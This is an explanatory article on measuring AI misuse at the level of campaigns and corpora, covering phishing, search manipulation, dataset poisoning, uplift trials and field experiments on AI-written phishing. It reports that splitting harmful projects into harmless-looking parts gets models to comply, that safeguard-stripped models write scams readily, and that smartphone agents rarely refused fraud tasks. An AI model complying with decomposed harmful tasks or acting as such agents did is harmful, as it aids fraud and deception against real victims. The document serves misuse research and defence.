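# Measuring AI misuse that happens outside the model's own interface

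## What it means for harm to arise at the level of a campaign or a corpus

A common way to measure AI misuse, the use of an AI system to do deliberate harm, is to give a model harmful requests and count how often it refuses. This method works poorly for phishing, in which an email poses as a message from a trusted sender to get the reader to click a link, open an attachment or hand over a password. Suppose an employee receives an email saying that a project deadline falls on Friday, with a link to the file. Either a project manager or a criminal could have written it. The harm depends on who sent the email, how many other people got it and what the link opens, and almost none of this is in the text.

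In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use phishing emails to argue that safety does not depend on the model alone. They point out that a model drafting a phishing email never receives the malicious web page or attachment, so the only way to make it refuse is to make it refuse to write any emails.

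The interaction level is what is visible in a single conversation or session with a model, including the request, the answer and any refusal. A campaign is a coordinated set of actions towards one goal, such as thousands of phishing emails from one operator. A corpus is a large body of text or code, such as a web archive or the data on which a developer trains a model. Harm arises at the level of a campaign or a corpus when nobody could work out its size, or even its existence, from any single message, page or conversation.

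Phishing is the clearest example of a campaign. Besides the wording of the email, its operator needs addresses, a way to deliver the mail, a site to capture passwords and a way to make money from them.

People manipulate search by publishing enough web pages, in the right places, that a search engine ranks them highly or an AI assistant cites them when it searches the web. Any one page may read like an ordinary product review or news story. The effect comes from the number of pages and from how little else there is to find on the topic.

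Dataset poisoning (or data poisoning) means placing material where a model's developer will collect it for training, to change how the model behaves. A poisoned document can look like any other web page or code file. It does harm only if it gets into the finished training set and changes the model's behavior.

### Why a single output is the wrong unit

The argument assumes that harm depends on context and on what the pieces do together. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor break a phishing attack into steps: scanning social media for personal details, identifying targets, writing the messages, and using the stolen credentials. They hold that none of these tasks is malicious in itself. That is hard to accept for using stolen credentials, but it holds well enough for writing the messages, and the plan that joins the steps is in the attacker's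 own code, which the model can't access. Someone can divide a harmful project into parts that each look harmless. In *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, models answered such parts more readily than openly malicious requests.

*Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026), a report on accounts the company had banned, gives an unusually clear example of how much context matters. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian social media network, generated seven posts with a single prompt, and six of them appeared on X under six different accounts. The most-viewed post, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, drew over 150,000 views, while the least-viewed, from an account with 827 followers, drew 57. Six posts are not many, and their wording differed, but a reader of the transcript could not have predicted a more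 than two-thousandfold gap in views.

Narayanan and Kapoor name two exceptions to this premise: child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and copyrighted text that a model reproduces from memory. They first listed non-consensual intimate images too, but withdrew the example after a reader objected that the model has no way of determining whether the person consented. A developer can refuse to generate any nude images without inconveniencing legitimate users too much, but cannot do the same with emails.

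The argument also assumes that any one provider sees only part of the context. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was increasingly disrupting threat actors (people or groups who attempt malicious operations) who appeared to use several AI models. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), one cluster of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to refine phishing automation that they wanted to run on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI also confirmed that it had disrupted an actor that its competitor Anthropic had recently flagged. Each company had only part of the record, and the emails' recipients had another part.

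If both premises are right, refusal rates and transcript reviews cannot by themselves measure the harm. The same transcript can come before a harmless reminder or a theft, and even a careful reader could not tell from it which one followed.

In October 2025, OpenAI recorded a case in which ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. Someone counting refusals would record the first exchange as a success. OpenAI found little damage from the campaign. The YouTube videos it found had single-digit views, and the best-performing image on the art site Pixiv had 108. The search probably missed some of the activity, since by the user's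 account the platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. On this evidence, the refusal did not stop the campaign, which failed for other reasons.

Refusal rates also depend on how openly malicious a task looks, which is a poor guide to the damage it does. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested AI agents that operate a smartphone. At the first step of a task, Gemini-3.1-Pro refused 7.2% of harassment tasks and 1.4% of online fraud tasks, while Seed-2.0-Pro refused 11.5% and 2.8%. The models refused almost no fraud tasks at this step, even though fraud does great damage. The rates were markedly higher when the researchers let agents run the whole task, so even one model's refusal rate on one set of tasks depends on whether refusals are counted only at the first step or throughout the task.

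Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), two researchers at the networking company Cisco, reach a similar view from the theory of risk in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. They note that a risk assessment has to identify a hazard, estimate how often it will occur and estimate the consequences. Testing a model identifies the hazard and covers part of the frequency. Their example is again phishing. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT, while an industry group's count fell suddenly after Freenom, a provider of free web domains, shut its programme down. Writing the emails may therefore never have been what limited phishing. Those figures predate today's models, and the two researchers allow that attackers may have been slow to adopt the tools. The episode does show that a capability can spread widely without the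 expected harm appearing in the counts.

### What blocking and account records can still do

The best objection is that refusals hinder attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that training models to refuse creates friction for casual attackers, and the British fraud study suggests that the friction is considerable. UK AISI ran more than 20,000 evaluations on 14 models, using multi-step tasks modelled on romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. It rated 88.5% of the responses low on actionability, meaning that they were of little direct use to a fraudster. Only 5 to 7% looked ready to use or showed specialist insight, and these came almost entirely from open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with weakened or missing safeguards. How much a model helped the fraudster depended on its safeguards and did not increase with larger or newer models. *AI Safety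 is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) takes a moderate position, concluding that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way do not help.

A provider can also look at more than one conversation. According to a footnote in AI Snake Oil's essay, an account may have made hundreds of queries, and an analyst who reads them together, perhaps with an actual attack as evidence of intent, has far more to go on than a model judging one query. Anthropic has since done this kind of analysis at scale. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity over one year, and scored each from 0 to 100 for risk. The number of attack techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score (r = 0.27, where 0 means no linear relation and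 1 a perfect one). The operator of an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 scored 100 with 30 techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more. The operator stood out for the software built around the model, which chained the stages of an attack together with little human involvement. Much of this activity would have looked ordinary to someone reading one request at a time.

That result shows that a provider can see a good part of a campaign, and it confirms that the campaign is the right thing to look at. But the 832 accounts all come from one company, which chose them because it had enough detail to classify them, and the risk score counts potential as well as observed consequences.

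The argument therefore holds, but in a narrower form than the title of the 2024 essay suggests. Safeguards in the model can reduce harm, and account records can expose campaigns that no single chat would reveal. But neither can show how large the harm is, because that depends on events outside the provider's records, such as clicks, payments, work done on other models, and whether documents entered someone else's training data.

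### Three hard cases

An attacker can run an open-weight model on private machines, where no provider can see how it is used. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, assumes such an attacker in its experiment because a criminal who wants secrecy would avoid a cloud service. This assumption is realistic, since the user behind the Takaichi campaign described locally deployed Chinese models, and Kapoor and Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, put open-weight models only months behind the best closed ones. The definition still covers this case because recipients, mail filters and banks can observe the emails even when the conversations are out of reach.

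Poisoned text written by hand is harder to classify. The AI system is the target, but the attacker had no help from a language model, so a study of what AI adds to an attacker's abilities would find nothing. Whether to call this AI misuse is partly a question of terminology. It belongs in this section because, as in the other cases, the harm lies in the corpus and becomes visible only in the behaviour of a model trained on that corpus, provided that investigators treat who did it and whether they used AI as separate questions.

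Companies can legally write or place web content so that AI assistants select and cite it, a practice marketers call generative engine optimisation. A hotel that rewrites its pages so that an assistant quotes the right check-in time deceives nobody, but a measurement of changed answers would detect it just as it would detect a network of fake review sites. The definition specifies the level at which to look for an effect, but not whether the effect is a harm. To decide that, someone has to judge whether the content is false or hides who is behind it, so counting optimised pages does not measure manipulation.

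### What researchers can measure

No single number captures this kind of harm. Researchers measure several quantities, and much confusion comes from quoting one as if it were another.

- Capability is what a model can do in a test. Lukošiūtė and Swanda put 100 realistic technical questions about intrusions to leading models, which mostly complied and were moderately accurate.
- Uplift is the difference AI makes compared with what the attacker could do without it. In the experiment by Czybik and colleagues, 3.9% of recipients clicked on generic phishing emails and 10.0% on emails that a model had personalised, though how much of that gap counts as uplift depends on the alternative the attacker had.
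- Prevalence is the share of a defined population that has some property. If 300 of 10,000 spam emails are AI-written, the prevalence is 3%.
- Inclusion is whether planted material ends up in a training set. If someone plants 1,000 documents and 40 survive the developer's filtering, the inclusion probability is about 4%.
- Observed misuse is what investigators have caught. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations in seven areas of harm between December 2025 and August 2026. The company picked the most notable and novel cases and warns that they "aren't typical misuse", so they give no frequency.
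- Impact is damage or change in the world. The operators of a romance scam that OpenAI traced to Cambodia appeared, from their own inputs to ChatGPT, to be taking in thousands of dollars a day, a claim that the company could not verify.

Most of these measurements rely on a few statistical ideas. One is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the same attacker had pursued the same targets without AI. Nobody can observe it directly. The Takaichi campaign comes close because it went ahead without ChatGPT, but its operators had other models, so it is weak evidence of what would have happened without AI.

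The standard solution to this problem is to randomly assign people to receive either the AI-written email or the comparison email. With enough people, the two groups are alike on average in caution, workload and everything else that affects clicking, so a difference in clicks larger than chance would produce must come from the emails. Threat investigations have no randomly assigned comparison group.

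A confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved a result. If 100 of 1,000 recipients click, the observed rate is 10%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 12%. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed the interval the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The interval accounts only for random variation, so if the recipients were all university staff, it doesn't show how bank employees would behave.

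A false positive is an item that a detector flags wrongly, and the false positive rate is the share of items without the property that it flags. When the property is rare, even a low false positive rate can greatly inflate an estimate of its prevalence. If 100 of 10,000 emails are AI-written, a detector that catches all 100 but also flags 2% of the human-written ones will flag 298 emails, 198 of them written by people. Reporting the share of flagged emails as the prevalence would give about 3%, three times the true figure.

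## Uplift: what AI adds to what an attacker could already do

Uplift puts a number on the counterfactual. Researchers give some people a task and an AI system, give others the same task under a baseline, usually a search engine and no AI, and compare how they do. The comparison can be a difference or a ratio:

- Uplift as a difference = success rate with AI − success rate under the baseline
- Uplift as a ratio = success rate with AI ÷ success rate under the baseline

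The ratio and the difference between success rates with and without AI can give opposite impressions. Suppose AI raises the share of people who fall for a cold investment pitch from 0.1% to 0.5%, and the share who obey a fake request from a colleague from 40% to 60%. The pitch has the larger ratio (5 versus 1.5), but the request has the larger difference (20 percentage points versus 0.4). If each scam has 10,000 targets, AI adds 40 victims to the pitch and 2,000 to the request. For everyday crime the difference is usually the better guide, because multiplying it by the number of targets gives the number of extra victims. The ratio is more useful for rare disasters, where a fivefold rise in a small chance matters even though the difference looks negligible. Anyone who reports only one of the two should also give the baseline rate, so that readers can calculate the other.

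Organizations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which proposes standards for such trials, the think tank RAND uses it for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while the UK AI Security Institute uses it for help to bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and has used it for gains from one model version to the next, a comparison that involves no humans.

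### Choices that fix the answer

Even with an agreed definition of uplift, the result depends heavily on the baseline, participants, outcome and effort limit that researchers choose before collecting data.

A search engine is a fair baseline for an attacker who has no other AI. Someone who already runs an older open-weight model gains only the new model's improvement over the old one. A gang that already employs a good writer may gain nothing from the model except savings on wages. The AI-written emails in the experiment by Czybik and colleagues might have shown no advantage if they had been compared with emails personalised by a human expert.

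The choice of participants matters because AI helps some users more than others, so a result for one group is weak evidence about another. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) set both a minimum and a maximum level of training for participants in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Amazon and Nemesys Insights study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. For the chemical part, participants needed at least one college-level course in the subject but could not have finished a degree in it. A complete beginner may fail even with help. A professional may not need the help, or may get more out of it by asking better questions and spotting wrong answers.

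Two studies from early 2026 show how much measured uplift can depend on the outcome being measured, so quoting either one alone could mislead. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on hard problems that they could solve at a computer. Those with access to leading models of mid-2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the web (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found that giving novices models of the same generation did not raise the share who completed the work in a real laboratory.

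Attackers care about cost as well as success. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite an analysis in which AI cost about a thirtieth as much as human labour on tasks that both could do. If a fraudster's costs fell that far, they could approach many more victims at the same success rate, but researchers who had recorded only success would report no uplift.

Effort covers time, training and the stage at which the AI is used. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and Hong and colleagues ran 39 sessions of four hours each. Gupta and colleagues distinguished between a model helping someone write a plan from scratch and helping someone revise an existing plan. The two kinds of help can differ a good deal, and an experiment that offers only one will miss the other.

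### The case for testing people

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual tests of a model, though much quicker than measuring uplift, leave out the user. A benchmark scores a model's answers to fixed questions. Outside experts may rate those answers for harm, but they don't try to use them. Red-teamers, who try to provoke a model into harmful output, tend to stop once they get it. These tests don't show what a person could do with the output, or whether the same person could have managed with a search engine.

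They recommend at least three conditions: people working alone with the tools they would normally have, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. Their main measure is the ratio U = HAI / H, where HAI is the performance of people with AI and H is the performance of people without it. The AI-only condition also lets researchers measure what the paper calls synergy, which is HAI divided by either H or the AI's own score, whichever is higher. Synergy below 1 means that the person and the AI together do worse than the better of the two alone.

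In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often beat novices who were using the same models, so the novices were not getting the best out of them. For work that a model can do from start to finish on a computer, a trial with novices may therefore understate what an attacker can get, because the attacker could give the model the whole task.

If nobody succeeds without AI, H is zero and the ratio U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny. That rule is sensible for large groups but risky for small ones, which may have no successes just by chance. If 5% of people can do a task unaided, a control group of eight will have no successes about two times in three. One of the earlier trials they list had eight people per condition.

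Researchers also can't ask volunteers to defraud pensioners or build weapons, so they have to use proxy tasks, harmless stand-ins that call on similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring how similar tasks are, then accepting a proxy only if results on it explain more than a quarter of the variation in results on related tasks. That threshold is lenient, and the test leaves out the most important comparison, with the harmful task itself, because nobody can run that task.

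A review of nine uplift evaluations calls for groups large enough to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and by that standard the evidence is limited. Four of the nine had no uplift figure. The published ratios ranged from 0.94, a slight disadvantage, for teams planning a biological attack, to 2.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on a similar planning task. Eight evaluations dealt with weapons, one with a cybersecurity challenge, and none with fraud, which is why the most careful trial available comes from biology, although phishing and scams are far more common.

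### Graded answers about fraud

The nearest equivalent for fraud is the UK AI Security Institute's study, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), which found that 88.5% of the models' answers were of little direct use to a criminal. For each type of fraud (romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft), the team imagined three attackers: a lone criminal without technical skills, a lone criminal with them, and an organised group. Police and policy experts helped check that the scenarios were realistic. The team then asked each model a fixed series of questions that followed a fraud from planning to expansion, stating the criminal purpose in some versions and disguising it in others.

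Each answer got a grade from 1 to 6 on each of two scales that the experts had helped to write. Actionability measures how close the answer is to finished material. A refusal scores 1, general information 2, a draft that needs work 3, and something ready to use 4. Information access comes closest to measuring uplift, because a 2 means roughly what a basic web search would turn up, and any higher score means the model did better.

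On the information access scale, 67.5% of answers scored 2 or below, so about a third beat the baseline. Most of those beat it by one level, by organising information more efficiently than a person could by hand, and only 7.5% reached level 4, the kind of detailed guidance usually confined to specialist communities. "Minimal" fairly describes the help with finished materials, but it slightly understates the help with information.

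Mai and colleagues also tested two "uncensored" models, which had been retrained to remove their safeguards. These gave ready-to-use material or better in 22.5% of answers, against 5.6% across all the models. The gap was much smaller on information access, 10.7% against 7.5%, and Mistral Medium, which had not been retrained this way, had the highest predicted score when the questions hid their purpose. Removing safeguards seems to make a model more likely to write the scam without adding much to the information it can provide about scamming.

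However, both uncensored models were small, and one was a version of Llama 3.1 with only 8 billion parameters. The larger and newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, all had their safeguards on. Bigger and newer models may therefore have been no more helpful because capability makes little difference to fraud, or because better safety training hid the difference. Testing a leading model without safeguards would separate these explanations, but the study did not do so. All its models date from 2025 or earlier.

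These results are grades given to answers, and no human attacker took part. The grades differed little between the three attacker profiles, but the profiles existed only in the wording of the questions, so the grades don't show whether an organised gang would use the answers better than a beginner. No one ran the searches either. Mai and colleagues mention a "standard web search baseline" in their online summary, but in the paper they explain that experts judged what a search would probably have found, and they list the lack of a real comparison among the limitations. Another language model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers. Its agreement with human experts on actionability was 0.72, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.85 among the experts themselves.

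The study could understate or overstate how much the models would help a criminal. A persistent criminal would have asked follow-up questions, which the fixed series did not allow, and might have got further. But a message that a grader considers ready to use may fool nobody. The study is good evidence of how readily 2025 models produced criminal material for someone making little effort to get around the safeguards, but it does not show whether any fraudster would have stolen more money.

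### A randomised trial in a laboratory

Between June and August 2025, Hong and colleagues had 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spend eight weeks on tasks that together model how a scientist produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked, including the AI summaries in search engines. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models beforehand. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests, so refusals are a less likely explanation of the result than they would be with an ordinary product.

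The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completion of three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed them. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

With nine successes in total, that interval is wide. It includes the possibility that AI cut the completion rate to a quarter, or multiplied it by two and a half. Before the trial, the researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a ratio of about 2.1, which lies inside the interval. The trial is therefore consistent with a doubling, but it rules out a large absolute gain for such novices in mid-2025. A standard calculation from the same counts puts the difference with AI between roughly 10 percentage points worse and 7 points better. The plan had assumed a gain of about 22 points, and experts and practised forecasters had predicted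 15.

Completion rates alone miss some of the help AI gave. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. The difference was just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had fixed in advance, but it fits the rest of the data better than "no effect" does. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

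In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis published by SecureBio and RAND in November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues went back to the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts and found that a good share of the failures came from the models' advice rather than the novices' lab skills. Many readers had instead taken the result as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only from practice, and that text can't supply it. One task included a design step that needed only a computer. The original coding suggested that 56 people in the AI group had got this step right, of whom 12 went on to succeed at the bench. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a design that could have worked, which raises the success rate for the hands-on part from 21% to as much as 41%.

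According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so a new trial could find more uplift. Although this is a prediction from transcripts, it is a strong reason not to quote the 2025 result as if it described current models.

The newer study by Gupta and colleagues, from July 2026, used written plans instead of laboratory work. Some participants planned an attack with only a search engine, some had a model from the start, and some began without one and used it to revise their plan on a second day. Reviewers who did not know the conditions sometimes rated the instructions in AI-assisted plans as highly as an expert's. But the team confirmed material uplift, meaning a gain over public tools that was both statistically significant and large enough to matter, in only the radiological domain, one of four tested.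 A model can give expert-level instructions and still add little if a non-expert can do nearly as well with a search engine. The team tested a model before release, and the results informed decisions about safeguards, so they do not describe the product that customers eventually used.

### From a trial to the world

Suppose a trial does find a large effect. To conclude that AI will cause correspondingly more harm, one has to accept four further premises:

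1. The task in the trial is the attacker's real bottleneck.
2. Attackers adopt the tool.
3. Defenders do not adapt.
4. The effect holds at scale.

The bottleneck premise can easily be false. A phishing gang that can write 10,000 emails a day but deliver only 1,000 gains nothing from writing 20,000. Phishing fell after Freenom's shutdown, which leads Lukošiūtė and Swanda to suspect that delivery was the bottleneck. They also cite the researcher Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, experiments on how convincing AI-written emails are may measure a quality that some scammers don't want. The laboratory trial has a similar gap, because Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain. Studies can also underestimate AI's uplift by testing the wrong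 task. If a romance-scam gang is limited by the staff it needs to chat with hundreds of victims for months, a study of single messages will miss where AI helps most.

Trials usually don't test whether attackers would adopt AI, because the researchers hand it out. Lukošiūtė and Swanda list four reasons why real attackers might adopt it: it cuts costs, lets them attack more targets at once, requires less skill or gets past defences. Phishing with AI seemed to meet all four, yet in early 2025 they saw little sign that attackers had adopted it widely. They compare this with research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a vision system. The founding paper had more than 18,000 citations, but they found no documented case of a criminal doing harm with the mathematical technique it inspired. That comparison no longer fits language models, because criminals have clearly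 adopted them, though it is uncertain how widely. Anthropic alone has since banned hundreds of accounts for malicious cyber activity, and OpenAI has traced working scams to its users. Criminals who find AI useless will drop it, so those who keep using it may gain more than the average volunteer in a trial.

Neither the fraud tests nor the laboratory trial included defenders. No bank queried a payment, and no supplier asked why a customer wanted the goods. Real defenders respond, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda note that the same advances that help attackers disguise malicious software may help defenders detect it. The model's developer is also a defender, and the laboratory trial lacked one of its tools, safety classifiers. It is uncertain how much such tools would have helped, since 89.6% of participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information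 despite the models' safeguards. The assumption that defenders don't respond is almost certainly false in the long run. In the short run it can be true enough to matter, because attackers can switch tools in an afternoon while a bank may take months to change its procedures.

Scale is the hardest of the four to check. A persuasive message may work on the first thousand recipients but fail on the next million, once filters recognise the pattern and newspapers have printed warnings. But when labour is nearly free, an attack that used to lose money on every target can become profitable, so the number of attacks grows even if the success rate does not. A trial that measures success per attempt can't detect this growth. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating a single study as evidence about one combination of model, people, task and setting,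 which is sound advice that headline writers rarely follow.

Forecasters who considered these steps together expected the risk of an outbreak to rise by a smaller factor than the uplift measured in the laboratory. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This is a judgement, and the same forecasters had overestimated the effect in the original trial. Still, it shows that people who take the risk seriously do not assume that harm rises in proportion to the uplift a trial measures.

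One objection to waiting until the harm shows up in crime figures or hospital records is that by then it is too late to act. Lukošiūtė and Swanda present a version of this objection to their own position, which is that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous, so broad testing works as an early warning. They agree that any risk assessment will miss things, but answer that researchers can't build defences against everything and need some way to choose.

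The laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running, according to a post by one of its co-authors for the AI testing organisation METR (2026). Developers who wait for a trial to show that they need a safeguard before building it will be at least one model generation behind. METR therefore proposes large trials about twice a year, quicker benchmark tests in between, and safeguards that are ready before a trial shows they are needed. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores between trials. This could work for computer tasks, but each kind of outcome would need its own prediction, because the same generation of models produced a fourfold gain on computer tasks and no clear gain in laboratory work.

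METR's schedule depends on the developer being able to tighten the safeguards later. That is possible when the model runs on the developer's own servers, but the developer of an open-weight model can't change copies that people have already downloaded. The type of harm matters just as much. Fraud losses build up over many small thefts, and banks and police can see them rise while there is still time to respond, so it is reasonable to ask for evidence on all four premises before restricting a useful tool. With a man-made epidemic, the first sign might be the outbreak itself, so it makes more sense to plan for the top of the confidence interval than for the middle.

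## Field experiments on AI-written phishing

Researchers can test phishing on real people fairly safely because many employers already send their staff simulated phishing emails, with links that lead to a training page. Adding some AI-written emails and counting the clicks measures uplift more directly than asking experts to grade a model's answers, although someone who clicks a link won't necessarily go on to enter a password.

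### Four kinds of email at one university

Czybik and colleagues ran the largest experiment so far on personalised phishing emails and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. Their subjects were 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, including researchers, administrators, technicians and working students. Earlier experiments reached more people (one had 36,699 participants), but their AI-written emails were the same for everyone.

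The team compared four kinds of email. The generic human-written email asked people to change their password for the university's file-sharing service, and closely followed a template from earlier awareness training. The generic AI email, which the team picked from three drafts by OpenAI's GPT-4o, invited staff to take part in a survey. For the personalised AI emails, a program searched the web for each recipient's address, and small language models running locally summarised the results, chose a plausible sender and wrote a matching email. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote the 100 personalised human-written emails, spending five minutes researching each person and two minutes writing each email.

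The web search found public information about 4,010 employees and nothing about the other 3,731. The team could not personalise emails to those 3,731, so it split them at random between the two generic emails. It sent the handwritten emails to a random 100 of the 4,010 and sorted the rest into three groups by how much the search had found. In each group, 200 people chosen at random got a generic email (100 of each kind), and everyone else got a personalised AI email.

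The published click rates are 24.2% for emails personalised by the human, 10.0% for those personalised by AI, 4.1% for the generic human email and 3.7% for the generic AI email. The team concludes in the abstract that AI personalisation "almost triples the click rate" compared with generic phishing.

### Does personalisation triple the clicks?

The exact ratio in the paper is 2.74, which is the click rate for all personalised emails, including those written by the human, divided by the rate for all generic ones. For the AI's emails alone, the ratio would be about 2.6. *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where two of the five researchers work, gives the figure as "three times" in the headline and 2.4 times in the text.

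The researchers also make a minor error in calculating the click rate. They say they use delivered emails as the denominator, which would give 10.4% (330 clicks on 3,177 emails), but their 10.0% comes from dividing by the 3,310 emails they sent.

The choice of recipients matters more. Every personalised email went to someone with public information, while 85% of the delivered generic emails went to people without any. Those two groups may well treat email differently. A professor with a web page probably hears from more strangers than a technician who doesn't have one. An appendix to the paper gives enough detail to compare like with like:

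| Email | Recipients | Clicks / delivered | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | With public information | 330 / 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a human | With public information | 24 / 99 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by AI | With public information | 18 / 264 | 6.8% |
| Generic, by AI | Without | 47 / 1,471 | 3.2% |
| Generic, by a human | With public information | 14 / 283 | 4.9% |
| Generic, by a human | Without | 65 / 1,635 | 4.0% |

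Among people with public information, personalising the AI's email multiplied the click rate by about 1.5 (from 6.8% to 10.4%). The AI's generic email got only 18 clicks, so the 95% confidence interval is wide (0.96 to 2.4) and just includes no effect. Counting emails sent instead of delivered gives a ratio of 1.7 (1.05 to 2.6), which just excludes no effect. Against the human's generic email, the ratio is 2.1 (1.2 to 3.5). Pooling the two generic emails gives 1.8 (1.2 to 2.5), or about 45 extra clicks per 1,000 delivered emails.

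These ratios deserve more weight than the headline figure because only they compare people whom the team assigned at random. They suggest that the AI's personalised emails did get more clicks, but probably closer to twice as many than three times as many.

Even the fairer comparison does not isolate the effect of personalisation, because the emails also had different subjects. The personalised ones tended to be about conferences, seminars and collaborations, while the generic ones were about a password and a survey. The subject, or lure, can greatly affect how many people fall for an email. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran ten simulated campaigns on more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation. One of the researchers, Dameff (2025), wrote on a slide in *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure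 Crafting*, "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate!" According to Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short*, the share of people who fell for the email ranged from 1.8% when it was about an Outlook password to 30.8% when it was about vacation policy.

The human-written generic email in Braunschweig was a password email too, and staff had seen others like it in training. A better generic lure might well have closed the gap. To rule this out, the team would have needed several generic lures, or the same conference invitation with and without the personal details.

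Surprisingly, the personalised AI emails were least effective on people with the most public information. This group clicked on only 6.3% of them, hardly more than the 5.5% for generic emails. People about whom the search had found little or a moderate amount clicked on 12.7% and 12.1% of the personalised AI emails, respectively. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models paraphrased long profiles and strayed from them, which made the emails vaguer. But the differences they measured are tiny. The typical email reused 17% of the profile's words in the group with the most information and 18% in the other two. Another possible explanation is that people with a large web presence are used to flattering invitations from strangers.

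In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers emails that GPT-4o had written at four levels of detail, from just the name of the workplace up to a coworker and a shared project. With each extra level, the odds that people said they would click rose by 28%, which compounds to about a doubling over the three steps. But more detail can also backfire, as participants said that wrong details made them suspicious, as did requests through an unusual channel. They knew that every email was fake and had no real link to click, so the survey is better evidence of why personal details work than of how often they work.

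### AI against human experts

In Braunschweig, the human's phishing emails succeeded more than twice as often as the AI's. Only 99 of the human's emails were delivered, so their true success rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%, but even the low end is well above the AI's 10.4%.

A smaller experiment found no such gap. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people around universities and randomly assigned each to receive one of four types of email. The control email, adapted from ordinary spam, got clicks from 12% of recipients. The email by human experts and the fully automated AI emails each got clicks from 54%, and AI emails that a human had checked and sometimes edited got clicks from 56%.

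Those percentages represent 3 of 26 people, 13 of 24, 14 of 26 and 14 of 25. The interval around the AI's 54% runs from about 36% to 71%, and the difference between the AI and the human experts could be as large as about 27 points in either direction. Heiding and colleagues describe the AI as "on par" with the experts, but the study was too small to detect a sizeable difference between them. It does show that the AI's emails outperformed the spam by at least about 20 points.

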